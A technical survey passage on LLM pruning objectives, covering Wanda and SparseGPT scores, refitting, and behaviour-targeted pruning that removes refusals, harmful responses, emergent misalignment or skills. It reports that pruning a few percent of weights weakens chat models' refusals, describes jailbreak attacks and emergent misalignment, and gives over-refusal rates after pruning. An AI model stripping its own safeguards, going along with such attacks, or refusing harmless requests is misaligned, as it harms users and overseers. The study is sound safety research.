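Large language models have a small number of internal features that are about 100 times larger than the rest, so magnitude pruning's assumption of equally strong inputs fails badly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight's magnitude by the size of its input. Their Wanda score for the weight from input j to output i is

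score(W_ij) = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all calibration tokens.

The score follows from SparseGPT's in a few steps. Start with W_ij² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj and set λ to 0. Then set all the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ to 0, which treats the inputs as uncorrelated. The diagonal entry for input j is ‖X_j‖², and inverting a diagonal matrix just replaces each entry by its reciprocal, so the denominator becomes 1/‖X_j‖². The result is

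W_ij² × ‖X_j‖² = (|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖)²,

the square of the Wanda score. Squaring does not change the ranking.

The squared Wanda score is also the exact reconstruction error from deleting one weight and leaving the others unchanged. It is the squared output change from the first three-weight example, summed over tokens. The score is an approximation only when several weights are deleted at once or the remaining ones can adjust. Sun and colleagues liken the relationship between Wanda and SparseGPT to that between Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. In the example above, Wanda deletes C because A and B have larger weights and their inputs are just as strong.

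Wanda needs one forward pass and no matrix inverse. Computing the scores for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 5.6 seconds with Wanda and 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA models on Wikipedia text after each method removed half the weights.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
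| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

Part of this improvement comes from the selection rule. Wanda ranks weights within each row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. When Sun and colleagues instead ranked weights across each whole layer of LLaMA-7B, Wanda's perplexity was 7.95. When they ranked weights within each column, the perplexity was 8.86. All three scores select the same weights in that case, because every weight in a column has the same input. Magnitude pruning can therefore close most of its gap to Wanda without data, by removing an equal share of weights from every input.

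The best way to group weights for ranking depends on the setting. Sun and colleagues found no similar benefit from ranking by row in image classifiers. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ranking by row is slightly harmful when the remaining weights are refitted after pruning.

### The data are part of the objective

X appears in both scores, so the objective depends on the calibration data. A new random sample from the same source makes little difference. Over five samples of web text, the perplexity of a model pruned with SparseGPT had a mean of 13.52 and a standard deviation of 0.075. Changing the source can matter much more. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that results varied more between sources with SparseGPT than with Wanda. A plausible reason, according to the paper, is that the data affect both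 the scores and the weight updates in SparseGPT, but only the input norms in Wanda.

#### Scores for 106 languages

Shamrai and Hamolia (2025), in *Deep Language Geometry*, used this dependence on data to compare languages, without pruning the model. For each language, they computed the SparseGPT score, W_ij² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj, of every weight using 524,288 tokens of text in that language. Because raw scores are not comparable between layers, they replaced each score with 1 if it was above its layer's median and 0 otherwise. This gave each language a string of 0s and 1s, with one digit per weight, and the distance between two languages was the number of positions where their strings differed.

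They did this for 106 languages with three models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B) and three text collections. A few languages were missing from some collections, which left 933 strings. They averaged the distances over models and collections, then grouped the languages with a standard clustering algorithm.

The groups partly matched known linguistic categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 against 18 broad language families and 0.43 against 35 narrower branches. Many languages were nearly as close to another group as to their own. Some unexpected links have plausible explanations. For example, Tajik is an Indo-European language but was close to a cluster of Turkic languages spoken in the same region. When Shamrai and Hamolia fine-tuned a model on a target language, adding text from a nearby language gave no significant improvement, so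 the distances did not prove useful for choosing training data.

Switching languages multiplies every score in a column by the same factor, because W_ij is the same for all languages and the denominator depends only on the input column. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, just 4,096 factors therefore determine how nearly 17 million scores change. The strings capture only which inputs are strong and hard to reconstruct from the others in a given language. Shamrai and Hamolia interpret a high score as a large contribution to modelling the language, but the score only predicts how much the layer's output would change if the weight were removed.

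#### OBC-Prune: weighting the tokens

*OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) changed how much each calibration token counts when pruning reasoning models. Earlier methods for such models already calibrated on the model's own reasoning instead of web text, but they weighted every token equally, whether or not the reasoning led to a correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues had the model attempt each maths problem 16 times and kept 128 problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. For each, they took one correct and one wrong attempt. To measure a sentence's effect, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it and computed the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Earlier sentences tend to have larger effects, so they subtracted the average effect of all the sentences before it. A softmax then turned the results into positive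 shares, e, that add up to 1 over the attempt. The weight of a token in a sentence with share e is

correct attempt: 1 + 2e

wrong attempt: max(0.1, 1 − 0.5e).

The objective becomes the weighted reconstruction error Σ_t w_t ‖(W − Ŵ)x_t‖², where x_t is the layer's input at token t and w_t is that token's weight. The only change to SparseGPT is that X diag(w) Xᵀ replaces XXᵀ, and the only change to Wanda is that its input norms are computed from the weighted sum of squares.

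The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, after Wanda removed half the weights in each of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. RAC calibrates on the model's own reasoning, and SSGR filters that reasoning by difficulty and length.

| Model size | Unpruned | C4 web text | RAC | SSGR | OBC-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 80.2 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
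| 7 billion | 88.6 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 71.6 |
| 14 billion | 91.4 | 77.2 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Every pruned column uses the same score, but changing the data and how they are weighted raises the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.0% to 71.6%. OBC-Prune also did well with SparseGPT. With half its weights removed, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It scored 41.7% with RAC, the best alternative, and 52.2% before pruning.

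It is less clear that the sentence-level weights cause the improvement. In an attempt with 50 sentences, the average share is 0.02, which gives a weight of 1.04 if the attempt is correct and 0.99 if it is wrong. Even if one sentence's effect is a full unit larger than each of the others, its tokens get a weight of only about 1.11 in a correct attempt. Wrong reasoning always keeps at least half its normal weight, so the pruner still protects it.

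Nguyen and colleagues tested the components on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using SparseGPT to remove 40% of the weights. Accuracy was 77.4% with the full method and 75.0% when every sentence in an attempt had the same share, each with a standard error of 1.9 points. Accuracy also moved by 0.4 points when they varied the floor of 0.1 in the formula for wrong attempts, although this cannot change the formula's result because 1 − 0.5e never falls below 0.5. Much of OBC-Prune's advantage may therefore come from its choice of problems and attempts.

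### Refitting the remaining weights

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, tested how much the score matters if the remaining weights can be retrained. After pruning, they trained one part of the model at a time to reproduce the original model's internal activity on web text, keeping the pruned weights at zero. Each part was usually a transformer block (an attention layer and an MLP layer). The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven tasks, with two of every four consecutive weights removed.

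| Model | Magnitude, before | Wanda, before | SparseGPT, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, after | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 58.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.7 |

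Refitting reduced the gap between magnitude and the best method from 18.2 points to 0.9 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gap after refitting is generally smaller in larger models, though not at every increase in size. In the Qwen family it is 3.8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.1 at 7 billion, but 0.9 at 72 billion. In LLaMA-2 it is 4.4 points at 13 billion and 0.7 at 70 billion.

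In the same experiments, an objective for a single matrix worked less well than one covering several matrices. Wagner and colleagues got a perplexity of 19.2 when they refitted each matrix of LLaMA-3-8B separately, and 10.7 when they refitted the attention and MLP parts of each block as units. Given the original model's inputs, individual matrices matched the originals about equally well in both cases. In the running model, however, earlier pruning alters each matrix's inputs, and the small errors accumulated much more after separate refitting. Groups that mixed attention and MLP matrices gave a perplexity of 12.1, so the benefit seems to come from adjusting several matrices together across a nonlinear step. This may also be why Sun and colleagues found that SparseGPT-style updates, which work within one matrix, did not improve Wanda at 50% sparsity.

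An engineer who has time to refit a model after pruning can compress it using a simple score, at least if the model is large. Refitting LLaMA-3-8B took 1.4 hours on one GPU, compared with three minutes for pruning alone. Large models seem to have many different sets of weights that can be removed with almost the same final accuracy, as long as the remaining weights are refitted.

Two scores can favor different weights and still produce pruned models with similar accuracy. In the example with A, B and C, deleting either A or B and refitting the other leaves the same error. If one pruner deletes A and another deletes B, the two pruned models perform equally well on the calibration data.

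Pruning methods can also differ in their effects when they disagree on only a small share of the weights. *All-in-One* (2026) reports that, in one layer of each of two models, Wanda and SparseGPT each chose over 90% of the same weights to prune as magnitude pruning. Yet magnitude pruning does far more damage before refitting, and it preserves less of the model's internal structure. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to measure how many of the original features survived pruning. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2, 79% of the features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning.

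## How is an objective written to remove a behaviour and spare the rest?

Removing one behaviour from a model takes two objectives. The researcher needs to find weights that matter to that behaviour and to little else, which ranking weights by loss on general data cannot do. One solution is to score every weight twice, once on a target set of examples of the behaviour to be removed and once on a preservation set of examples of what the model should still do. The researcher then prunes the weights that score high on the target set but not on the preservation set.

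Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used this approach to find the weights that chat models depend on to decline harmful requests. To decline well, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm and write a sensible reply. Much of this is also needed to answer harmless requests, so the weights that score highest on refusals include many that the model needs for everything else.

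Wei and colleagues therefore subtract one set of weights from another. They score each weight on refusals and on general instructions, using the absolute SNIP score or the Wanda score, and rank the weights within each row of a matrix. Let Sˢ(q) be the top q% by score on the refusals and Sᵘ(p) the top p% by score on the general data. The selected set is

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p),

which contains every weight that is in Sˢ(q) but not in Sᵘ(p). In two Llama 2 chat models, it came to about 3% of the weights. Removing them weakened the models' refusals but had little effect on general benchmarks. (The paper calls single weights "neurons".)

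One could instead subtract one score from the other, but the losses on the two datasets can differ greatly in size, so someone would have to decide how to balance preservation loss against target loss. The set difference needs only the two rankings, but its cutoff is sharp, and a weight just outside the top p% gets no protection. The values of p and q also have to be found by trial and error. Wei and colleagues searched from 0.1% to 90% for each.

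### Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, kept the set difference but changed the target score from absolute to signed. A revised version of the paper, retitled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, calls the method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). It works as follows:

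1. For each prompt and response in the target set, compute the first-order score, −w × ∂L/∂w, of every weight. Average over the examples, keeping the sign.
2. Compute the same quantity on the preservation set, but take the absolute value for each example before averaging.
3. Take the top fraction q of weights by target score and the top fraction p by preservation score.
4. Set to zero every weight that is in the target group but not in the preservation group.

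Orgad and colleagues write the score with the opposite sign, so they prune the weights with the most negative scores. Their text also describes the score as an estimate of how much the loss would increase, which is correct only after reversing the sign.

The table shows the selection for five weights, with two examples in each set. Each entry is the predicted rise in loss on one example if that weight is removed. The target group is the two weights with the highest target scores, and the preservation group is the two with the highest preservation scores.

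| Weight | Target examples | Target score (signed mean) | Preservation examples | Preservation score (mean absolute value) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | pruned |
| B | −0.9, −0.7 | −0.8 | 0, 0.1 | 0.05 | kept, not in target group |
| C | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.9 | kept, protected |
| D | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | kept, not in target group |
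| E | 0.9, −0.9 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | kept, not in target group |

The target group is A and C, and the preservation group is C and E, so the method prunes only A. It does not replace C with another weight, so it prunes fewer weights than the target group contains. Shapira and colleagues protect weights first and then prune a fixed number, so they would remove A and D.

With absolute target scores, E would score 0.9 and B 0.8, so they would form the target group instead. E is protected, so only B would be pruned, and B suppresses the unwanted response. Orgad and colleagues report that pruning weights of this sign makes their models more harmful.

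The direction of a weight's effect matters much less for protection. If preservation scores were signed, C's two effects would cancel, so the method would protect D and E and prune C, despite C's large effect on both examples. Orgad and colleagues add that the sign is more sensitive to noise than the size, and harder to interpret. They found that signed target scores with absolute preservation scores gave the best trade-off between removing harmful responses and preserving other abilities.

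The preservation score also takes more computation than the signed score. The average of signed scores equals the weight times the average gradient, so the gradient of the average loss is enough. The average of absolute values can't be computed from the average gradient, so the preservation score needs a separate gradient for every example.

### Removing harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues applied the method to three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The target set was 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, with another 100 held back for choosing p and q. Because the models normally refuse such requests, the responses to them came from a version of each model with its refusals disabled. The preservation set was 412 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, excluding any related to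 safety. Using 412 examples worked better than using 128, and using more brought no meaningful improvement.

Scores were also much more useful when the researchers left out of the data the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in a chat. They suspect that with the markers present, the method picks out weights that process the chat format.

They chose the p and q that gave the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, among settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on the validation requests. If no setting did, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness that lost no more than a tenth of the accuracy. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates responses from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail, so a response that complies but contains nothing usable scores low.

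The method pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 0.001% is 140,000 weights. The protected group was 10 times as large as the target group in both Qwen models (0.01% against 0.001% in the smaller one) and 17.5 times as large in Llama (0.07% against 0.004%). If the final share in Llama was 0.001% or less, at least three-quarters of its target group must also have ranked in the top 0.07% for general instructions. Most of the weights that best support harmful responses would then also matter for ordinary ones, and subtracting the protected group would spare them from pruning.

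The table shows how pruning affected two of the models. The harmfulness and coherence scores are for AdvBench requests combined with an attack, a technique for getting past a model's refusals.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness under attack (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Coherence of those responses (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
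| Harmful requests refused without an attack | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average accuracy on other benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Pruning almost eliminated harmfulness but lowered accuracy by four or five points. For Qwen, part of the drop in harmfulness coincided with less coherent text, and some pruned models responded to harmful requests by repeating a single character. Their answers to trivia questions stayed about as coherent as before, so the breakdown was mostly confined to harmful requests.

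The effect was weaker on new requests under the strongest attack, which combined two techniques. On HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, Llama's harmfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after pruning. The pruned Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 0.13 and 0.46, respectively. Orgad and colleagues also tested five other kinds of attack. Pruning reduced harmfulness in all 12 combinations of model and attack they report. The reduction was more than 75% in nine combinations, and the smallest was 32%.

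#### Do the scores pick out the right weights?

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned an equally small set of random weights, with the same number from each matrix and the same distribution of magnitudes. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the number and size of the pruned weights don't explain the result.

They also kept the top-scoring weights and pruned the next group instead. Harmfulness fell again, but less than when the top-scoring weights were pruned. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew with the strength of the attack. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. The score therefore ranks the weights usefully, but the behaviour depends on more weights than the method removes.

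Orgad and colleagues claim only that the selected weights are necessary for harmful responses. Pruning can show that the behaviour weakens without those weights, but not that they are sufficient to produce it. They almost certainly are not, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and an understanding of the request. The claim of necessity also applies only to the model without further training, since fine-tuning on harmful examples partly restores the behaviour.

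A search through the layers suggests that the pruned weights do not form a single step that every harmful response has to pass through. If they did, pruning only those in a few neighbouring layers should have the full effect. This worked for refusals, where pruning weights selected with Wei and colleagues' method in five to seven consecutive layers (11% to 16% of the model) was enough. For harmful responses, the smallest range that worked in Llama was half the model, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

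#### The cost to nearby topics

General benchmarks can miss damage to a model's answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues tested for this damage with ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Apologised, before | Apologised, after |
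|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway, while Llama mostly stopped answering. Llama also became worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. When asked whether a harmless request was harmful, it wrongly said yes 32% of the time, up from 2% before pruning. The smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 0% to 8%.

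The over-refusal may be partly due to the preservation set, which contained no examples related to safety. Nothing in the objective therefore rewarded sparing harmless answers on sensitive subjects. Adding such answers to the set might reduce the over-refusal, but it would also protect some weights that harmful responses use.

### Do different kinds of harm depend on the same weights?

AdvBench covers many kinds of harm, so a set of weights selected using all of it could be a collection of smaller sets, each for one kind. Orgad and colleagues tested this by building target sets from a single category and measuring the effect on another. For example, to test whether weights for writing malware also support privacy violations, they removed every target example that involved both. They labelled the examples with a language model and then checked by hand. They ran a test only when at least 50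 target examples remained, because using smaller sets often damaged the model's general ability.

Pruning for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful responses in all the others, even between categories with little obvious connection, such as malware and hate speech.

They also compared the selected weights directly using the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 500 have an index of 500/1,500, or 0.33. In every model, the weights selected for different harm categories overlapped more with each other than with the weights selected for answering TriviaQA questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

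TriviaQA is a rather easy comparison, however. Its answers are short facts, while harmful responses are usually longer and often give instructions, so some of the overlap between harm categories could come from their shared form. Protecting the weights that matter for Alpaca, which also contains instructions, should remove part of this effect. A stronger control would use harmless instructions of the same length and style as the target set. The transfer results are better evidence because they measure a change in behaviour instead of the similarity between lists of weights.

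Even behaviours that seem closely related can have little overlap in their selected weights. Orgad and colleagues selected separate sets of weights for producing harmful responses, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting that it is. No two sets had a Jaccard index above 0.033, which for sets of equal size means sharing about 6% of their weights. Yet pruning for one ability sometimes impaired another, as when removing weights for refusal made the models' explanations of harm worse. A small overlap therefore does not prove that two behaviours are independent, because weights can contribute to a behaviour without ranking high enough to enter its set.

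### Aligned and pretrained models

A pretrained language model has only learned to predict text. Developers then use alignment training to make it follow instructions and, usually, refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues asked whether this training makes harmful responses easier to separate from other abilities. For each model, they tried many values of p and q and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

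The table gives these reductions as percentages. The stronger attack also disables the model's refusals, so the researchers used it only on models that had further training.

| Model family | Pretrained | After further training | After further training, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 92.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
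| Mistral-7B | 18.3 | 65.5 | 12.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1 | 99.1 | 72.8 |

Llama, Mistral and OLMo show a large gap between the pretrained model and the later one, but the Qwen models do not. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of refusal. That would fit the hypothesis, but only three of the five comparisons support it directly.

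Some of the reduction comes from extra refusals. Under the weaker attack, pruning raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35% to 59%. Across models, larger reductions in harmfulness tended to go with larger increases in refusal (a correlation of 0.66). The stronger attack helps to separate extra refusals from a loss of the ability to produce harmful text. Mistral's model, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of 65.5% under the weaker attack and only 12.2% under the stronger one. Pruning seems to have made it refuse more without greatly reducing its ability to produce harmful text. In Llama and Qwen, most of the reduction remained under the stronger attack.

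OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, so we can see when the change happened. Under the stronger attack, the reduction was 38.5% after training on example responses, 83.1% after direct preference optimisation (training the model to prefer the better of two responses) and 72.8% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to refuse, and that further alignment training then concentrates the ability to produce harmful responses in fewer weights. They caution that showing what drives this concentration would take a more controlled experiment. The stages differ in data and amount of training as well as method, and the results come from a single model.

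How well the method works also seems to depend on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, it could not separate harmful responses from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. It could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of accuracy. The separation was best at 14 and 32 billion, and the experiments did not include larger models.

### A behaviour the method could not separate

Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual knowledge, to test whether B-TAP could remove any ability and leave the rest intact. If it could, its success with harmful responses would reveal little about how models organise them. They used each model's responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions as the target set and tried a range of values for p and q.

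No setting removed factual knowledge alone. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on the questions. Pruning for harmful responses, by contrast, could nearly eliminate them before accuracy fell much. Orgad and colleagues take this difference as evidence that harmful responses rely on a specialised set of weights, while factual knowledge relies on weights that many abilities share.

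The comparison is uneven because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to responses with specific, relevant information. A model that has lost factual knowledge will therefore score lower on harmfulness even if nothing else about it has changed. But answering a trivia question doesn't require any ability to write harmful text, so some of the asymmetry would appear however the weights were organised. A better control would be another narrow behaviour that also depends on factual knowledge, such as giving recipes or legal information.

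The method's other failures support the general point that a behaviour cannot always be separated from the rest of what a model does. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues could not remove the ability to detect harmful requests without also destroying factual accuracy and coherence, although they could in Qwen. When they used refusals as the target set, the method did not properly remove refusal.

### Emergent misalignment

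Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may suggest stealing when someone asks for help with their marriage. Orgad and colleagues asked whether removing weights before fine-tuning could prevent this.

They used datasets of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. They took 1,000 examples from each as a target set and kept 5,000 for fine-tuning. They scored the weights and pruned the selected ones before fine-tuning the model, so the target scores came from a model that had not yet learned the behaviour. These scores measured how much each weight helped that model produce the bad advice.

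Emergent misalignment was measured by asking each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, so risky financial advice did not count if the model had been trained on it.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for every model and dataset. Pruning random weights of the same magnitudes had no such effect. Pruning weights selected using one subject, such as medical advice, often reduced the misalignment caused by another, such as financial advice. The selected sets of weights also overlapped more with one another than with the weights for TriviaQA. The results within a single subject may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Orgad and colleagues chose p and q to minimise emergent misalignment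 on that same subject.

The bad advice spread less to other subjects in the pruned models, even though they had learned to give it just as well as the unpruned models. A language model scored the models' answers to the prompts in the target set from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the trained behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.54 or less. Afterwards, pruned and unpruned models had almost the same high scores.

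Pruning with the extreme-sports data significantly reduced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding ability, though other settings of p and q might have avoided this.

In the original version of the paper, Orgad and colleagues attributed emergent misalignment to the same concentration of weights that supports harmful responses. They argued that if many kinds of harm share a small set of weights, fine-tuning on one kind will affect the others. In the revised version, they tested this by pruning weights selected using harmful responses, then fine-tuning the models on the three datasets. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than when they selected weights using the bad advice itself. They now treat complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment as distinct problems.

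## What other objectives have been used to remove concepts?

Set-difference selection uses only the two rankings, so it ignores how far apart a weight's two scores are. Other methods combine the two scores into one number or compare them directly. The simplest divide the target importance by the preservation importance or subtract one from the other. The ratio and the difference can select different weights.

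| Weight | Target importance | Preservation importance | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |

The ratio ranks Q first and the difference ranks P first. Removing P affects the target behaviour ten times as much as removing Q, but affects everything else fifty times as much. If the effects of deletions are additive, removing ten weights like Q would affect the target as much as removing P, with a fifth of the damage to everything else. The ratio therefore suits someone who can delete many weights but must limit the damage, while the difference suits someone who can delete only a few.

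The difference also depends on the scale of the two importances. If the preservation importances were three times as large, P's difference would be −5 and Q's would be 0.7, so the difference would now select Q. The ratios would shrink to 0.67 for P and 3.3 for Q, but their ranking would not change.

The ratio can be large for an unimportant weight if the denominator is small. A weight with importances of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, although removing it would change almost nothing. Adding a small constant to the denominator reduces this problem. With a constant of 0.01, that weight's ratio drops to 0.1, while P and Q score 2.0 and 9.1. But a constant of 1 reverses the order of P and Q, which then score 1.67 and 0.91.

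### The ratio in selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a ratio to remove whole skills from language models, such as writing code. They scored neurons instead of single weights. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, and removing it means zeroing the weights that lead into it and out of it. The score of neuron n is

score(n) = I(forget data, n) / (I(retained data, n) + ε),

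where I is the neuron's importance on a dataset and ε is a small constant. The method removes the neurons with the highest scores.

Pochinkov and Schoots scored a neuron's importance with a statistic of its activation (its value on each token), without measuring loss. They observed that most neurons are close to zero on most inputs, and took zero to be a default that carries no information. A neuron therefore matters to a dataset if its activation on that dataset often departs from zero. They tried four statistics: how often the activation is positive, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The mean absolute value worked most reliably.

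The score favours neurons that are active on the forget data and close to zero on the retained data. It does not measure how strongly a neuron influences later layers. Multiplying both importances by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights would not fix this, because the same factor would appear in the numerator and denominator and (apart from ε) cancel.

In the main experiment, the forget data were computer code and the retained data were the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, because other neurons can take over the role of a removed one. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, next-token prediction accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 5%, and by 80% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by about 20%.

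How well this works depends on the skill and the model. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. For several models, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap they achieved between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gap was 59.6 points when they pruned MLP neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, it was about 46 points for both kinds of neuron. OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the two models also differ in other ways.

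They also used the method to reduce toxic text. Removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama 2 7B lowered the share of its generated comments that were toxic from 1.5% to zero. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after a second removal of the same size, its MMLU score was 0% and its perplexity was above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second removal included MLP neurons with very large activations, on which the whole model depended.

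A ratio of importance on the concept data to importance on the retained data gives no special protection to neurons that are important on both. A neuron with importances of 1,000 and 300 has the same ratio as one with importances of 0.1 and 0.03, and subtraction would select the first neuron before the second. Set-difference selection would probably protect the first neuron, because it would rank near the top on the retained data.

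#### A ratio for single weights

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, from 2026, applies the ratio to single weights. Its importance is the Wanda score over response tokens. Dividing a weight's score on unsafe responses by its score on safe ones gives

|W_ij| × u_j / (|W_ij| × s_j + ε),

where u_j and s_j are the sizes of input j on unsafe and safe responses. The weight's magnitude appears above and below the line, so if ε is negligible, the score is just u_j / s_j. If an input is three times as strong on unsafe responses, a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 on that input both score 3. The formula assigns a number to every weight, but in effect it ranks the inputs. The constant ε only tips the balance towards larger weights.

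The selection rule then does much of the work. The method gives each component of the model, such as one of its weight matrices, a total score based on its highest-scoring weights. It removes 10% of the weights in one component, rescores the model, and repeats until at least 3% of the weights are gone. The best version uses beam search, which keeps several partly pruned models at each step and compares their losses on safe and unsafe examples. This comparison is a difference of losses, so the ratio proposes deletions and a difference chooses among them. (The paper defines the difference as safe loss minus unsafe loss and keeps the models with the highest values. Its stated aim, to preserve safe responses and degrade unsafe ones, calls for the lowest.)

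In Mistral-7B, beam search cut the rate of unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.17%. But the pruned model refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10, fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Pruning 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass left 11.2% of responses unsafe and an MT-Bench score of 2.70.

Refusals of harmless requests rose less in two larger Mistral models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they rose from 17.7% to 25.3%, while unsafe responses fell from 24.2% to 4.33%.

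### Contrast in ConceptPrune

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, removed concepts from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". For each set of prompts, they computed the Wanda score S_ij of every weight in the second matrix of each feed-forward layer (the image model's equivalent of an MLP layer). At each denoising step, they selected a weight if it met two conditions:

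1. S_ij on the concept prompts is in the top k% of its row.
2. S_ij is higher on the concept prompts than on the reference prompts.

A weight could score high on "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" because it helps produce the style or because it helps produce the cat. Chavhan and colleagues added the second condition to exclude weights that mainly help produce the cat.

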